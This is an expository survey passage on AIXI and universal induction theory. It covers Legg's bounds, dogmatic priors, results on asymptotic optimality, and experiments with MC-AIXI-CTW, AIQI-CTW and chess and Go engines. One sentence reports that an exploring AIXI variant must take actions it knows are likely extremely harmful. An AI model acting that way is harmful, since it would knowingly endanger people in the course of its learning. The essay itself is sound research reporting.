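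The predictor no longer needs the count if the programs that generate the sequences must print each bit within *T* steps. A short program can run all programs of up to *n* bits, discard any that are late or wrong, and predict whatever most of the rest predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining, so the predictor makes at most *n* mistakes. Its code stays the same as *n* grows, apart from the few digits needed to write *n* down.

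The price is about 2^(*n*+1) × *T* steps for every bit, roughly what AIXItl needs per action for programs of the same length.

Legg describes a single fixed predictor that goes further. It learns to predict every sequence whose *n*th bit can be computed in fewer than 2^*n* steps, at least from some point on. After *n* bits of data, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each, so predicting the 101st bit takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. A sequence that defeats this predictor must reach or exceed the limit of 2^*n* steps infinitely often. Beyond the 400th bit, that is more computation than Lloyd's estimate for the whole history of the universe. Nothing in nature could therefore have generated very much of a sequence that requires a long predictor.

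Part of Legg's lower bound still holds under the time limit. The contrary sequence takes only slightly longer to generate than the predictor takes to guess, so a predictor that was both much shorter than *n* bits and faster than *T* would fail on a sequence it was supposed to learn. A short predictor must therefore be slow, but the argument does not show that it must be 2^*n* times slower. That is the slowdown from trying every possibility, and a cleverer search might be much faster.

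Cryptography relies on the assumption that no such shortcut works against a good cipher. A short program with a 128-bit key can quickly print a stream of bits that looks random. A predictor that has the key can predict the whole stream, but without those 128 bits it may, as far as is known, have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

Legg also proves that in any consistent formal system, once *n* is large enough, no proof can show that a particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to *n*. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it describes. The length of the search program grows only with the logarithm of *n*, but the predictor it prints must have a complexity of about *n*, which is a contradiction when *n* is large. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits and concludes that the development of very general predictors must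 become mainly experimental. However, this theorem also depends on including sequences with no time limit. The fixed predictor for time-limited sequences can be proved to work in one paragraph, so the theorem does not rule out finding a practical general method by mathematics.

Practical predictors also do not have to learn every sequence. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, point out that the environment that defeats an agent is about as complex as the agent itself, and that the world does not generally seem to be adversarial. They make an exception for environments that are themselves learning agents, which could lead to an arms race in complexity "without bound". Someone who trades in a market or defends a computer network is therefore closer to Legg's worst case than a weather forecaster is.

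### An ideal agent that does nothing

Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable, so Legg's theorem does not apply to it. It has a short definition and learns every computable sequence, and changing its reference machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. AIXI has no such limit because, unlike a predictor, it does not see the right answer after every choice. Hutter had already warned that no acting agent can have error bounds like those for prediction.

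Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad the outcome can be. They take any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted average of all environments for as long as the agent follows that policy. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever. They then construct a reference machine that assigns this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary average a weight of ε/2, where ε is small.

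As long as the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected reward for deviating satisfies

$$\text{value of deviating} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01, deviating is worth at most 0.0099, so AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because it can keep AIXI following any policy that earns a little reward. In one of their examples, AIXI is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly, but it follows a policy that gets only every third bit right and does worse than random guessing. The threat has no effect on an AIXI that cares only about its next reward.

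With ε = 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Those bits would cause a predictor to make only a few extra mistakes, but they can determine whether the agent ever does anything.

This undermines the optimality claims for AIXI. If the ordinary machine defines the Legg-Hutter measure, AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If a suitable machine defines the measure instead, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, but the same is true of every policy, because for any two policies there is an environment that rewards one and punishes the other forever once they first differ. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the machine. *Nonparametric General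 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to other classes of environments by adding a heavily weighted copy of each environment that punishes deviation from a chosen policy.

Even with unlimited compute, the AIXI equation does not define a capable agent until someone chooses its universal Turing machine. But the proof of this shows only that there is a machine on which the agent fails, and nobody would choose that machine by accident. On an ordinary machine, a program that punishes every deviation from idleness has a counterpart of about the same length that rewards deviation, and the two should roughly cancel out.

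### Whether agents learn to act well in the end

An agent with a poor prior might still learn to act well eventually. Lattimore and Hutter call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, its expected reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. They call it weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, but they take up an ever smaller share of its time.

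In 2010 Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI meets the weak standard. His proof also covers every other agent that updates a fixed prior in the same way. In some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring, and after that nothing can correct its beliefs about the actions it avoids. Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), argues that this behaviour is still the most rational one. That fits the definition of AIXI, which gives up reward for information only when it expects the information to bring at least as much reward later.

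Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent meets the strong standard. Suppose that choosing Up always gives a reward of 0.5, choosing Down gives nothing, and each reward counts 1% less than the one before. A strongly optimal agent has to settle on Up, so after some point it never again chooses Down 29 times in a row. A second environment is identical until that point, but from then on 29 Downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further Down. The agent never makes that run, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. It keeps earning 0.5, while always choosing Down would be worth about 0.75.

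No deterministic agent that a computer can run can meet even the weak standard, because an environment can run a copy of the agent and reward only the opposite of the action it chooses, as in Legg's proof.

Agents that explore at random can do better. The chance that such an agent tries a long run of Down can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it, so the agent loses less and less by exploring but still finds the hidden reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. They prove that it meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) analyses a simpler method, in which the agent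 picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without simulating its environment or planning ahead. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a small fixed share of the time when it acts at random. It can come arbitrarily close to the strong standard if the hypotheses it considers include the truth about its own future rewards. A universal agent therefore does not need an explicit world model, at least when compute is unlimited.

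| Agent | Best known result |
|---|---|
| AIXI | fails even the weak standard |
| Any deterministic agent | fails the strong standard |
| Any deterministic agent that a computer can run | fails the weak standard |
| Thompson sampling | expected gap to the best policy shrinks to zero |
| Cohen and colleagues' exploring agent | meets the strong standard with a bounded horizon |
| Kim and Lee's agent | comes arbitrarily close to the strong standard, under their condition |

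These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because they compare the agent only with what is possible from its current position. An agent that walks into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on. The definition in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) has the same feature. Leike and Hutter add that one exploring version of AIXI has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum discussion of the 2020 paper, one participant advises against exploration and suggests that a person or another trusted party collect the information that the agent could not safely collect itself.

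### Choosing the reference machine

The other possible repair is to find a natural reference machine and rule out the dogmatic ones. Markus Müller tried this in 2010 using a random walk from machine to machine, in which shorter translators make a step more likely. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often would be the natural ones, but Müller proved that no stable pattern exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

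*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) starts instead from the fact that data alone never determine a prediction. Suppose a function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and we know that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. About 288 quintillion functions fit, divided equally among the 19 possible values at 0. Most people would guess that the value at 0 is 0, because they prefer simple rules. Past success cannot justify this preference, because inferring from past problems that it will work on the next one is itself a prediction. Every successful learner, including evolution, must therefore start with some bias that did not come from data.

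They propose favouring what is accessible to the learner over what is simple in some absolute sense. They give the reference machine an extra tape *q* that holds all the information the learner already has, which could be a snapshot of the web or the weights of a trained network. Short programs that can read this tape get the most weight. If the learner has access to a more suitable machine, the tape already contains a description of it, so the choice of the original machine matters much less.

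They prove a guarantee for the resulting predictor, M^*q*. Its loss *L* on data *x* is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to the bits that actually occurred. For any rival predictor μ with code *p*,

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le I^q(p : x) + c$$

Here I^*q*(*p* : *x*) is the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not on the tape. If this is 50 bits, the rival can be ahead by at most 50 bits in total, plus a constant. The paper also proves that no short program can be expected to create much of this information from nothing, even with random numbers.

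This is a good answer to the dispute for prediction, because it replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with a question about what the learner has access to. Philosophers such as Tom Sterkenburg and Sven Neth have challenged Solomonoff's method as a standard for induction. The guarantee does not settle that debate, since it ensures only that no accessible rival does much better. It also does not extend to agents, because a dogmatic prior can survive any amount of background data if the punishing environment is consistent with all of it until the agent deviates. M^*q* is also incomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any predictor a computer can run may fall infinitely far behind a rival that takes about as long to run and confidently predicts the opposite.

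They also distinguish what a learner could work out from what it has to observe. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, was out of reach in 1960, but they write that with unlimited computation to search for good predictors, "perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer". No amount of computation in 1960 could have supplied the later history of art and politics or the measurements of telescopes that did not yet exist. This limit is a better reason than Legg's theorem to think that learned content matters. Compute can in principle replace a missing method, but an agent dealing with particular people and institutions needs facts about them that only observation can provide.

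## Experiments with direct approximations

The proofs about AIXItl and Legg's predictors concern programs that must work in every environment or on every sequence up to some limit. A few researchers have kept the structure of AIXI's equation, restricted it to a smaller set of environments, and tested the resulting agents on games and puzzles. These agents play small games almost perfectly, but nobody has shown that they can master large problems.

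### From programs to short memories

The most literal way to approximate AIXI is to keep programs as the hypotheses and try fewer of them. Brute force is enough in very small settings, and in 2006 Jan Poland and Hutter studied AIXI's behaviour in repeated games where each of two players has only two moves. In 2008 Sergey Pankov proposed drawing programs at random, in proportion to their weight under the universal prior. Sampling avoids listing every program, but not the factor of 2^*l*. A particular 100-bit program comes up about once in 10³⁰ draws, so the method works only if much shorter programs, or very many equivalent ones, can do the same job.

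Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that replaces AIXI's sum over programs with context tree weighting (CTW) and its expectimax search with random sampling of possible futures. The "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, the name for this kind of sampling.

Context tree weighting is a data compression method, published in 1995, that predicts a string one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees. Each tree branches on the most recent bit, then perhaps on the bit before it, and so on down to a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. For example, one leaf might hold 0.3 for all histories that end in 1, 0. These probabilities come from counts. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a leaf's context so far, the leaf's probability is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

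Each tree starts with a weight of 2^−Γ, where Γ is the number of bits needed to describe the tree's shape. This is the universal prior on a small scale, since simpler trees count for more. With a memory of at most one bit, there are only two trees. Suppose the agent has seen 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and uses the first bit only as context:

| Tree | Starting weight | Probability it gave to 1, 0, 1, 0 | Weight afterwards | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
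|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1/2 | 3/128 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| Looks back one bit | 1/2 | 18/128 | 6/7 | 5/6 |

The tree with a memory predicted the alternating bits better, so it now has six times the weight of the other tree. The mixture gives the next bit a 79% chance of being 1.

The number of trees grows extremely fast with the length of the memory. There are 5 trees with a memory of up to two bits and 458,330 with up to five. With 32 bits, the shortest memory in the experiments, the number of trees has more than 700 million digits. CTW nevertheless computes the exact weighted average over all of them, by applying one formula at each node *n* of a single large tree:

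$$P_w^n = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\mathrm{count}}^n + \tfrac{1}{2} P_w^{n0} P_w^{n1}$$

The first term is the probability of the data if the tree stops at this node and uses one pair of counts for everything below it. The second is the probability if the tree looks one bit further back and treats the two cases separately. A new bit updates only the nodes on one path through the tree, so the work per bit is proportional to the length of the memory and does not increase as the history gets longer.

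CTW avoids AIXItl's factor of 2^*l* because its hypotheses are trees that share parts, and the calculation for one part can be reused in every tree that contains it. Arbitrary programs do not share parts in this way.

Using suffix trees narrows the set of hypotheses considerably. A suffix tree with limited memory cannot express the rule that a reward arrives on every prime-numbered cycle, although a very short program can. It also cannot take into account a key that the agent picked up 200 moves ago, unless something in the recent bits still shows it.

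### Planning by sampling

In the Pacman game described below, the agent has 4 actions and there are 2¹⁶ possible observations, so for brute-force expectimax, looking four moves ahead means about 5 × 10²¹ sequences on paper. The planner in MC-AIXI-CTW samples a few hundred of them. It builds a search tree and stores, for each action it has tried after each imagined history, the average reward that followed. To decide which action to try next after a history *h*, it picks the one with the highest value of

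$$\frac{\hat{V}(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here V̂(*ha*) is the average reward found so far for action *a*. Dividing it by the horizon *m* and the range of possible rewards, β − α, scales it to between 0 and 1. *T* counts how often the planner has visited *h* or tried *a* there. The second term is large for actions the planner has rarely tried, and the constant *C* sets the term's weight. The planner therefore uses most of its samples on promising actions but never stops trying the others. With unlimited samples, its estimates converge to those of expectimax.

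One cycle of the Pacman agent runs as follows:

1. Starting from the real history, the planner simulates a game of four moves. It chooses each action by the formula above, or at random once it leaves the part of the search tree it has already built.
2. It draws each response from the predictions of the context trees and updates the trees as if the response had really happened.
3. At the end of the simulated game, it adds the total reward to its averages and reverses the updates. It repeats these steps 500 times.
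4. The agent takes the action with the highest average, or occasionally a random one.
5. The environment returns 16 bits of observation and 8 bits of reward. A separate context tree predicts each of these 24 bits, and all 24 trees now update their counts.

The temporary updates in step 2 let the planner account for what the agent would learn along the way. In principle, this gives the agent the same reason to explore that AIXI has. But information often becomes useful only beyond the planner's short horizon, so Veness and colleagues add random actions. In Pacman, nearly all the early actions are random, and their share halves about every 69,000 cycles.

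Veness and colleagues also prove that the agent's estimate of any fixed policy's performance converges to the true value if the environment depends only on a limited number of recent cycles and the trees' memory is long enough. If the environment also has no traps, they argue that the average reward approaches the best possible, though they concede that this argument is not fully rigorous.

### Eight small tasks

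The first tests were eight standard problems, several of which hide important information from the agent. The researchers let the agent learn for a while, switched off its random exploration, and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. With enough experience and enough search, it came close to optimal play on all eight:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Cycles of experience | Simulated games per decision | Seconds per decision |
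|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | find the right cell out of four without seeing anything | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | reach the cheese, seeing only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | work out which of two doors hides a tiger and open the other | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | the same, but sit to listen and stand to open | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | reach one corner without seeing anything | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
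| Tic-tac-toe | beat an opponent that moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | exploit an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | play a three-card poker game against an ideal opponent | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

The Tiger problem shows why the agent needs to search ahead. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points and opening the door with the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the right door 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the indicated door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent listens again and hears the same thing, it can be 97% sure, and opening the door is worth about 6.7. The planner has to sample enough futures to find that listening twice is worthwhile and to account for a rare mistake that loses 100 points. Although the game has only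 three actions, this took 25,000 simulated games and more than ten seconds for every decision.

Kuhn poker required little search but a lot of experience. The deck has three cards, and each player can only bet or pass. Against an ideal opponent, the agent can average at most 1/18 of a chip per round. Mistakes therefore tend to lose few chips on average, which probably makes them hard to detect in the data. A person can work out much of the correct strategy from the rules, but the agent is not given them and has to infer everything from counts.

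Veness and colleagues compared their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, with two other general learners. U-Tree, from 1996, groups histories into states and splits a state when its histories lead to significantly different rewards. Active-LZ, from 2010, builds its model with a technique from file compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both wherever they could be compared. U-Tree did well on most tasks, but its statistical tests were so slow that 50,000 cycles could take two days. Active-LZ learned slowly, and it could not attempt tic-tac-toe because it has to go through every possible observation in each cycle. However, U-Tree and Active-LZ usually needed less computation per decision on these small tasks, since they act on stored estimates rather than searching.

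The agent fairly outperformed methods of the same kind, although the researchers had to write their own version of U-Tree because no public one existed. Nobody gave the agent the rules of any game, but its generality depended partly on the researchers, who chose the memory length, the planning horizon and the amount of exploration separately for each task. The horizon ranged from 2 cycles for poker to 12 for the grid.

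### Pacman with four moves of memory

The largest test was a version of the arcade game Pacman on a 17 by 17 maze. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and the agent observes only a small part of the current one. It receives 16 bits that indicate which adjacent squares are walls, in which directions a ghost or food is visible, whether there is food within two, three or four squares, and whether a power pill is active. The agent loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. It gains 10 points for eating a food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

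The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. Its score rose with more experience and more search. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. It is hard to say how good the agent was, because nobody knows the best possible score and Veness and colleagues did not test U-Tree or Active-LZ on this game.

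The settings probably explain much of this behaviour. One cycle of Pacman takes 26 bits, including the action, and the context trees had a memory of 96 bits, so the agent remembered fewer than four moves. It also planned only four moves ahead. In an empty corridor, every four-move route would score about equally badly. The listed rewards include nothing for catching a ghost, so a chase would increase the agent's reward only indirectly, by making the maze safer, and probably too late to fall within the four moves it planned.

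Veness and colleagues wrote that their agent will perform poorly if no suffix tree with limited memory can predict its environment well, and that it will need prohibitive amounts of experience if only a large tree can. They considered it unrealistic to expect this agent to cope with real images or audio.

### Better questions about the past

Later work has mostly tried to enlarge the set of hypotheses while keeping the calculation efficient. An exception is AIXIjs, which John Aslanides released in 2017. It runs AIXI and several related agents on small gridworlds in a web browser, to compare and demonstrate them rather than to tackle larger problems. In its simplest set-up, the agent knows the map and the rules and is uncertain only about which square gives rewards.

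The 2010 paper had suggested a more ambitious design, in which a context tree branches on the answers to any yes-or-no questions about the history, such as whether the infection rate has risen in the last ten cycles, instead of on the most recent bits. The same efficient formula still works. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) built an agent that does this in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*. Because a long list of questions would make the trees too large, the agent first tests random subsets of the list and keeps the questions that help predict rewards.

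They tested it on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people, built from real email contacts. In each cycle the agent received imperfect test results and could do nothing, vaccinate one fifth of the population, or quarantine some share of it, starting with the best-connected people. Positive tests and interventions lost the agent points, and ending the epidemic earned a large bonus. U-Tree and another older method did not improve on this task, but the new agent learned sensible strategies. When vaccines were weak, it quarantined people almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. When vaccines were strong, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine at well-chosen moments.

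This is a much larger problem than Tiger or Kuhn poker, but people supplied much of the knowledge the agent needed. The researchers generated 1,489 questions for the agent to choose from, including questions about infection rates among the best-connected people and about which actions the agent had recently taken. The choice of questions was also critical. When a random forest, a standard selection method, chose them instead, the agent's performance got worse during training.

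The agent's main mistake was to keep vaccinating the same people, even though a third vaccination has no effect in this simulation. It could not learn this because none of the 1,489 questions on its list recorded enough about past vaccinations. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expect that better domain knowledge would solve the problem. They judge the agent's behaviour possibly optimal in only one of their experiments and describe finding a good practical approximation of AIXI as an open problem. They also regard their results as strong evidence that the theory can eventually lead to useful agents.

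Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter later made this dependence on people part of an agent's design. A human operator can give the agent new candidate models while it is running, and a method called Hedge shifts weight towards the models that have been predicting well. This addresses a weakness of the earlier agents, which can never recover if their fixed set of hypotheses leaves out something important. But the missing knowledge then comes from the operator rather than the algorithm.

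### Removing the search

The most recent experiment simplifies the agent instead. Kim and Lee built AIQI-CTW, a working version of their universal agent that predicts rewards without planning. Its context trees predict the total reward over the next few cycles. The true total is available only after those cycles have passed, so the agent rotates through several sets of trees so that each set has its past results when its turn comes.

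Kim and Lee compared this agent with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 by 4 grid, running each experiment with eight random seeds. For the same computing time, AIQI-CTW earned more reward on all three tasks. It decides much faster because it does not search, so it fits many more cycles of experience into each minute.

The comparison favours the new agent in one respect. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW far less than it had needed for near-optimal play in 2010:

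| Task | Simulated games per decision, 2010 | Same, 2026 | Cycles of experience, 2010 | Same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 5,000 | 200 | 10,000 | up to 10,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 250 | 200 | 5,000,000 | up to 10,000 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 500 | 40 | 25,000 | up to 10,000 |

They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more compute. The experiment therefore shows that learned estimates of future reward lead to better play than search when computing time is short. It does not show that they lead to better play when compute is plentiful, or that either agent could handle a larger problem. All three tasks come from the 2010 paper and are far smaller than its Pacman game.

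### Whether money would close the gap

MC-AIXI-CTW is close to optimal on the small tasks, although people sometimes say that approximations of AIXI perform poorly. But nobody has shown how to get from these tasks to large ones. The Pacman agent plays tolerably, the epidemic agent relies on questions that people wrote for it, and no direct approximation has learned from photographs or ordinary text.

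Lack of effort is part of the explanation. Very few people have worked on these agents, and some of them wrote several of the papers. Veness and colleagues used one computer with eight processor cores, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues used one with twelve. At one operation per clock cycle, the eight-core machine from 2010 would need about 160 million years to perform the 10²⁶ operations of a frontier training run. Nobody has run MC-AIXI-CTW with a large amount of compute, so nobody knows how well it would do.

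Early results also suggested that the agent would improve. Its Pacman score was still rising with more experience and more search, and an early parallel version of the planner gave promising results on four to eight cores. In another preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues replaced the random moves in the simulated games with moves that a context tree had learned to predict from the planner's own earlier choices. The agent became noticeably better at the cheese maze, and other tasks showed a similar effect. The learned moves are a learned heuristic in the sense used here, and they helped the agent by making better use of the samples rather than by requiring a faster computer.

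But suffix trees have a weakness that more computing power cannot easily fix. A tree branches on the most recent bit first and works backwards, so it can use a bit 20 places back only after branching on the 19 more recent bits. If those 19 bits are irrelevant noise, they split the agent's experience among 2¹⁹, or 524,288, separate contexts. Each context has its own counts, which are not shared with the others, so every further bit of noise doubles the experience the agent needs. A camera image contains thousands or millions of bits, most of which are irrelevant to any particular prediction.

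Veness has similarly argued that a hundred years of Moore's law, the trend for chips to double in power about every two years, would significantly improve even the current agent, and that its predictions would keep getting better with more processing power. But he thinks the agent would never come near the full power of Solomonoff's method, because its set of hypotheses is so much smaller.

A rough calculation supports both halves of this judgement. A hundred years of Moore's law is about 50 doublings, which would make the computer about 10¹⁵ times faster. The agent would play Pacman far better, since it could simulate many more games and look much further ahead. But if each irrelevant bit doubles the experience required, 50 doublings allow only 50 more such bits, and a black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels has 64. Even that assumes a simulated environment that speeds up along with the computer,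 since the agent could not gather experience from the real world any faster.

This argument counts only against the design's suffix trees. The planner in MC-AIXI-CTW can use any model that predicts the next response, and Veness and colleagues pointed out that such models can be combined, or replaced with ones that work on whole numbers, letters or pixels rather than single bits. More funding could have paid for the search for a better predictor. However, AIXI's equation does not specify which smaller set of hypotheses suits the real world, so researchers would have had to find that set without guidance from the theory.

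## Experiments that separate planning from the learned model

The planner and the predictor in MC-AIXI-CTW are separate programs, so researchers can replace one without changing the other. This is the most direct way to find out whether an agent's ability comes from its planning or from what it has learned, and the answer depends on the task. In small puzzles with unknown rules, most of the difficulty is in learning the world model. In chess and Go, the rules already provide a complete world model, and the difficulty is in finding good moves with limited computation.

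### A simpler planner for the same model

Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search in their agent with a simpler method, one-step rollouts. For each available action, this method simulates many games that start with that action and continue with random moves, then picks the action with the highest average reward. Tree search also begins with random moves, but it gradually concentrates on the continuations that have done well, so it can find plans that depend on a particular sequence of actions. Both versions had the same kind of context trees, amount of experience, horizon and number of simulated games per decision.

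| Task | Average reward with tree search | Average reward with one-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 1D maze | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Six of the eight scores barely changed. Veness and colleagues believe this is because their test tasks were modest, so that an accurate model of the environment mattered more than multi-step planning.

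The Tiger problem supports this explanation. On average, listening loses fewer points than opening a door until two results match, and then opening the indicated door earns points. The right action at every stage is the one with the best immediate reward, so an agent with an accurate model doesn't need to plan further ahead.

Extended Tiger adds the requirement that the agent sit to listen and stand up before opening a door, so the value of standing up depends on what the agent does next. In the one-step planner's simulations, the next moves are random. After standing up, the simulated agent opens the tiger's door as often as the other one, and opening a door loses 35 points on average. Standing up therefore looks like a mistake even when the agent knows where the tiger is. The one-step planner's average reward was −0.97, close to the −1 it would earn by listening forever, so it probably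 listened most of the time.

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper. Scissors scores zero on average against random play, but one time in three it loses to rock, which guarantees that paper will win the next round. This strategy averages 0.25 points a round, exactly what the agent scored with tree search. Simulations that continue at random give the agent no reason to risk the loss, because losing to rock helps only if the agent plays paper next.

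The one-step planner still looks ahead, since it simulates whole games in the learned model. The experiment therefore compared coordinated plans with uncoordinated lookahead, rather than comparing planning with no planning. There is less evidence from experiments that keep the planner the same and change the model. An earlier version of MC-AIXI-CTW used a cruder context tree and did about as well or slightly worse. The epidemic agent from the previous section was more sensitive to its model, and its performance got worse during training when a standard method chose the model's questions.

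*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) kept both the model and the tree search and changed only the random moves in the simulated games. It replaced them with moves from a context tree that had learned to predict the agent's own decisions, as Veness and colleagues had done in a preliminary test. After 10,000 cycles with 500 simulated games per decision, the average reward rose from −1.0 to 1.08 in the cheese maze, from −0.29 to 0.5 on Tiger, and from 0 to 0.24 on the 4 × 4 grid. Rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker showed no significant difference.

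These gains come from a single run per task, and the version with random moves probably explored too little. In 2010 it averaged 1.28 in the cheese maze after only 2,500 cycles, with the same number of simulated games. About 2,200 of those cycles were random exploration, compared with about 200 of the 10,000 cycles in the later experiment. The learned moves seem to have helped the agent compensate for less varied experience.

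### Chess and the minimax rule

The rule for perfect chess is much older than good chess programs. John von Neumann published his minimax theorem in 1928, and Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could use the minimax rule to play chess. In 1997, Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match. An average position has about 30 legal moves, so a program that followed every line of play for 40 moves by each side would examine about 10¹¹⁸ sequences. That is close to Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ operations for the whole history of the universe.

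Strong programs search only a small part of this tree and estimate who is winning at the positions where they stop. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the strongest engines now use neural networks for these estimates. Stockfish 16 uses a small, fast network trained on data from an earlier version of Stockfish that used handwritten rules of thumb.

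Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included programs with and without search. The results are on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero is a later program based on its design.

| Player | Search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, network that suggests moves | none | 1,777 |
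| AlphaZero, network that evaluates positions | none beyond the next move | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero, complete | 400 simulations | 2,470 |
| Leela, network that suggests moves | none | 2,292 |
| Leela, network that evaluates positions | none beyond the next move | 2,418 |
| Leela, complete | 400 simulations | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | none | 2,299 |
| Stockfish 16 | 0.05 seconds for each legal move | 2,711 |
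| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds for the whole position | 2,935 |

In AlphaZero and Leela, search adds 440 to 480 rating points to the better of the program's two networks. A better network can be worth almost as much, since Leela's evaluation network without search is only 52 points below AlphaZero with search. How a program divides its search time also matters. Two versions of Stockfish use the same minimax rule and, with about 30 legal moves per position, about the same total time, but the version that chooses how to divide that time among the moves is 224 points stronger.

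Ruoss and colleagues' own network has 270 million parameters and plays without search. To train it, they took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network learned to predict these evaluations, and it plays the legal move it scores highest. In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

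The network cannot have done this by memorising positions, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. It remained about 400 Elo points weaker than the version of Stockfish it learned from. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but then doubling it added only 40, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may require a better design or better training rather than a larger network.

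### Go with and without search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Its system, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules of Go and random play and learned entirely from games against itself. AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The tree search explores mainly the moves that the network rates as likely, and it uses the network's estimate instead of playing each game to the end.

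The search usually picks better moves than the network does alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

Silver and colleagues also entered the finished network in a tournament without its search, so it played the move it rated most likely. The other programs had five seconds per move.

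| Player | Elo | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | beat the European champion in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | – |

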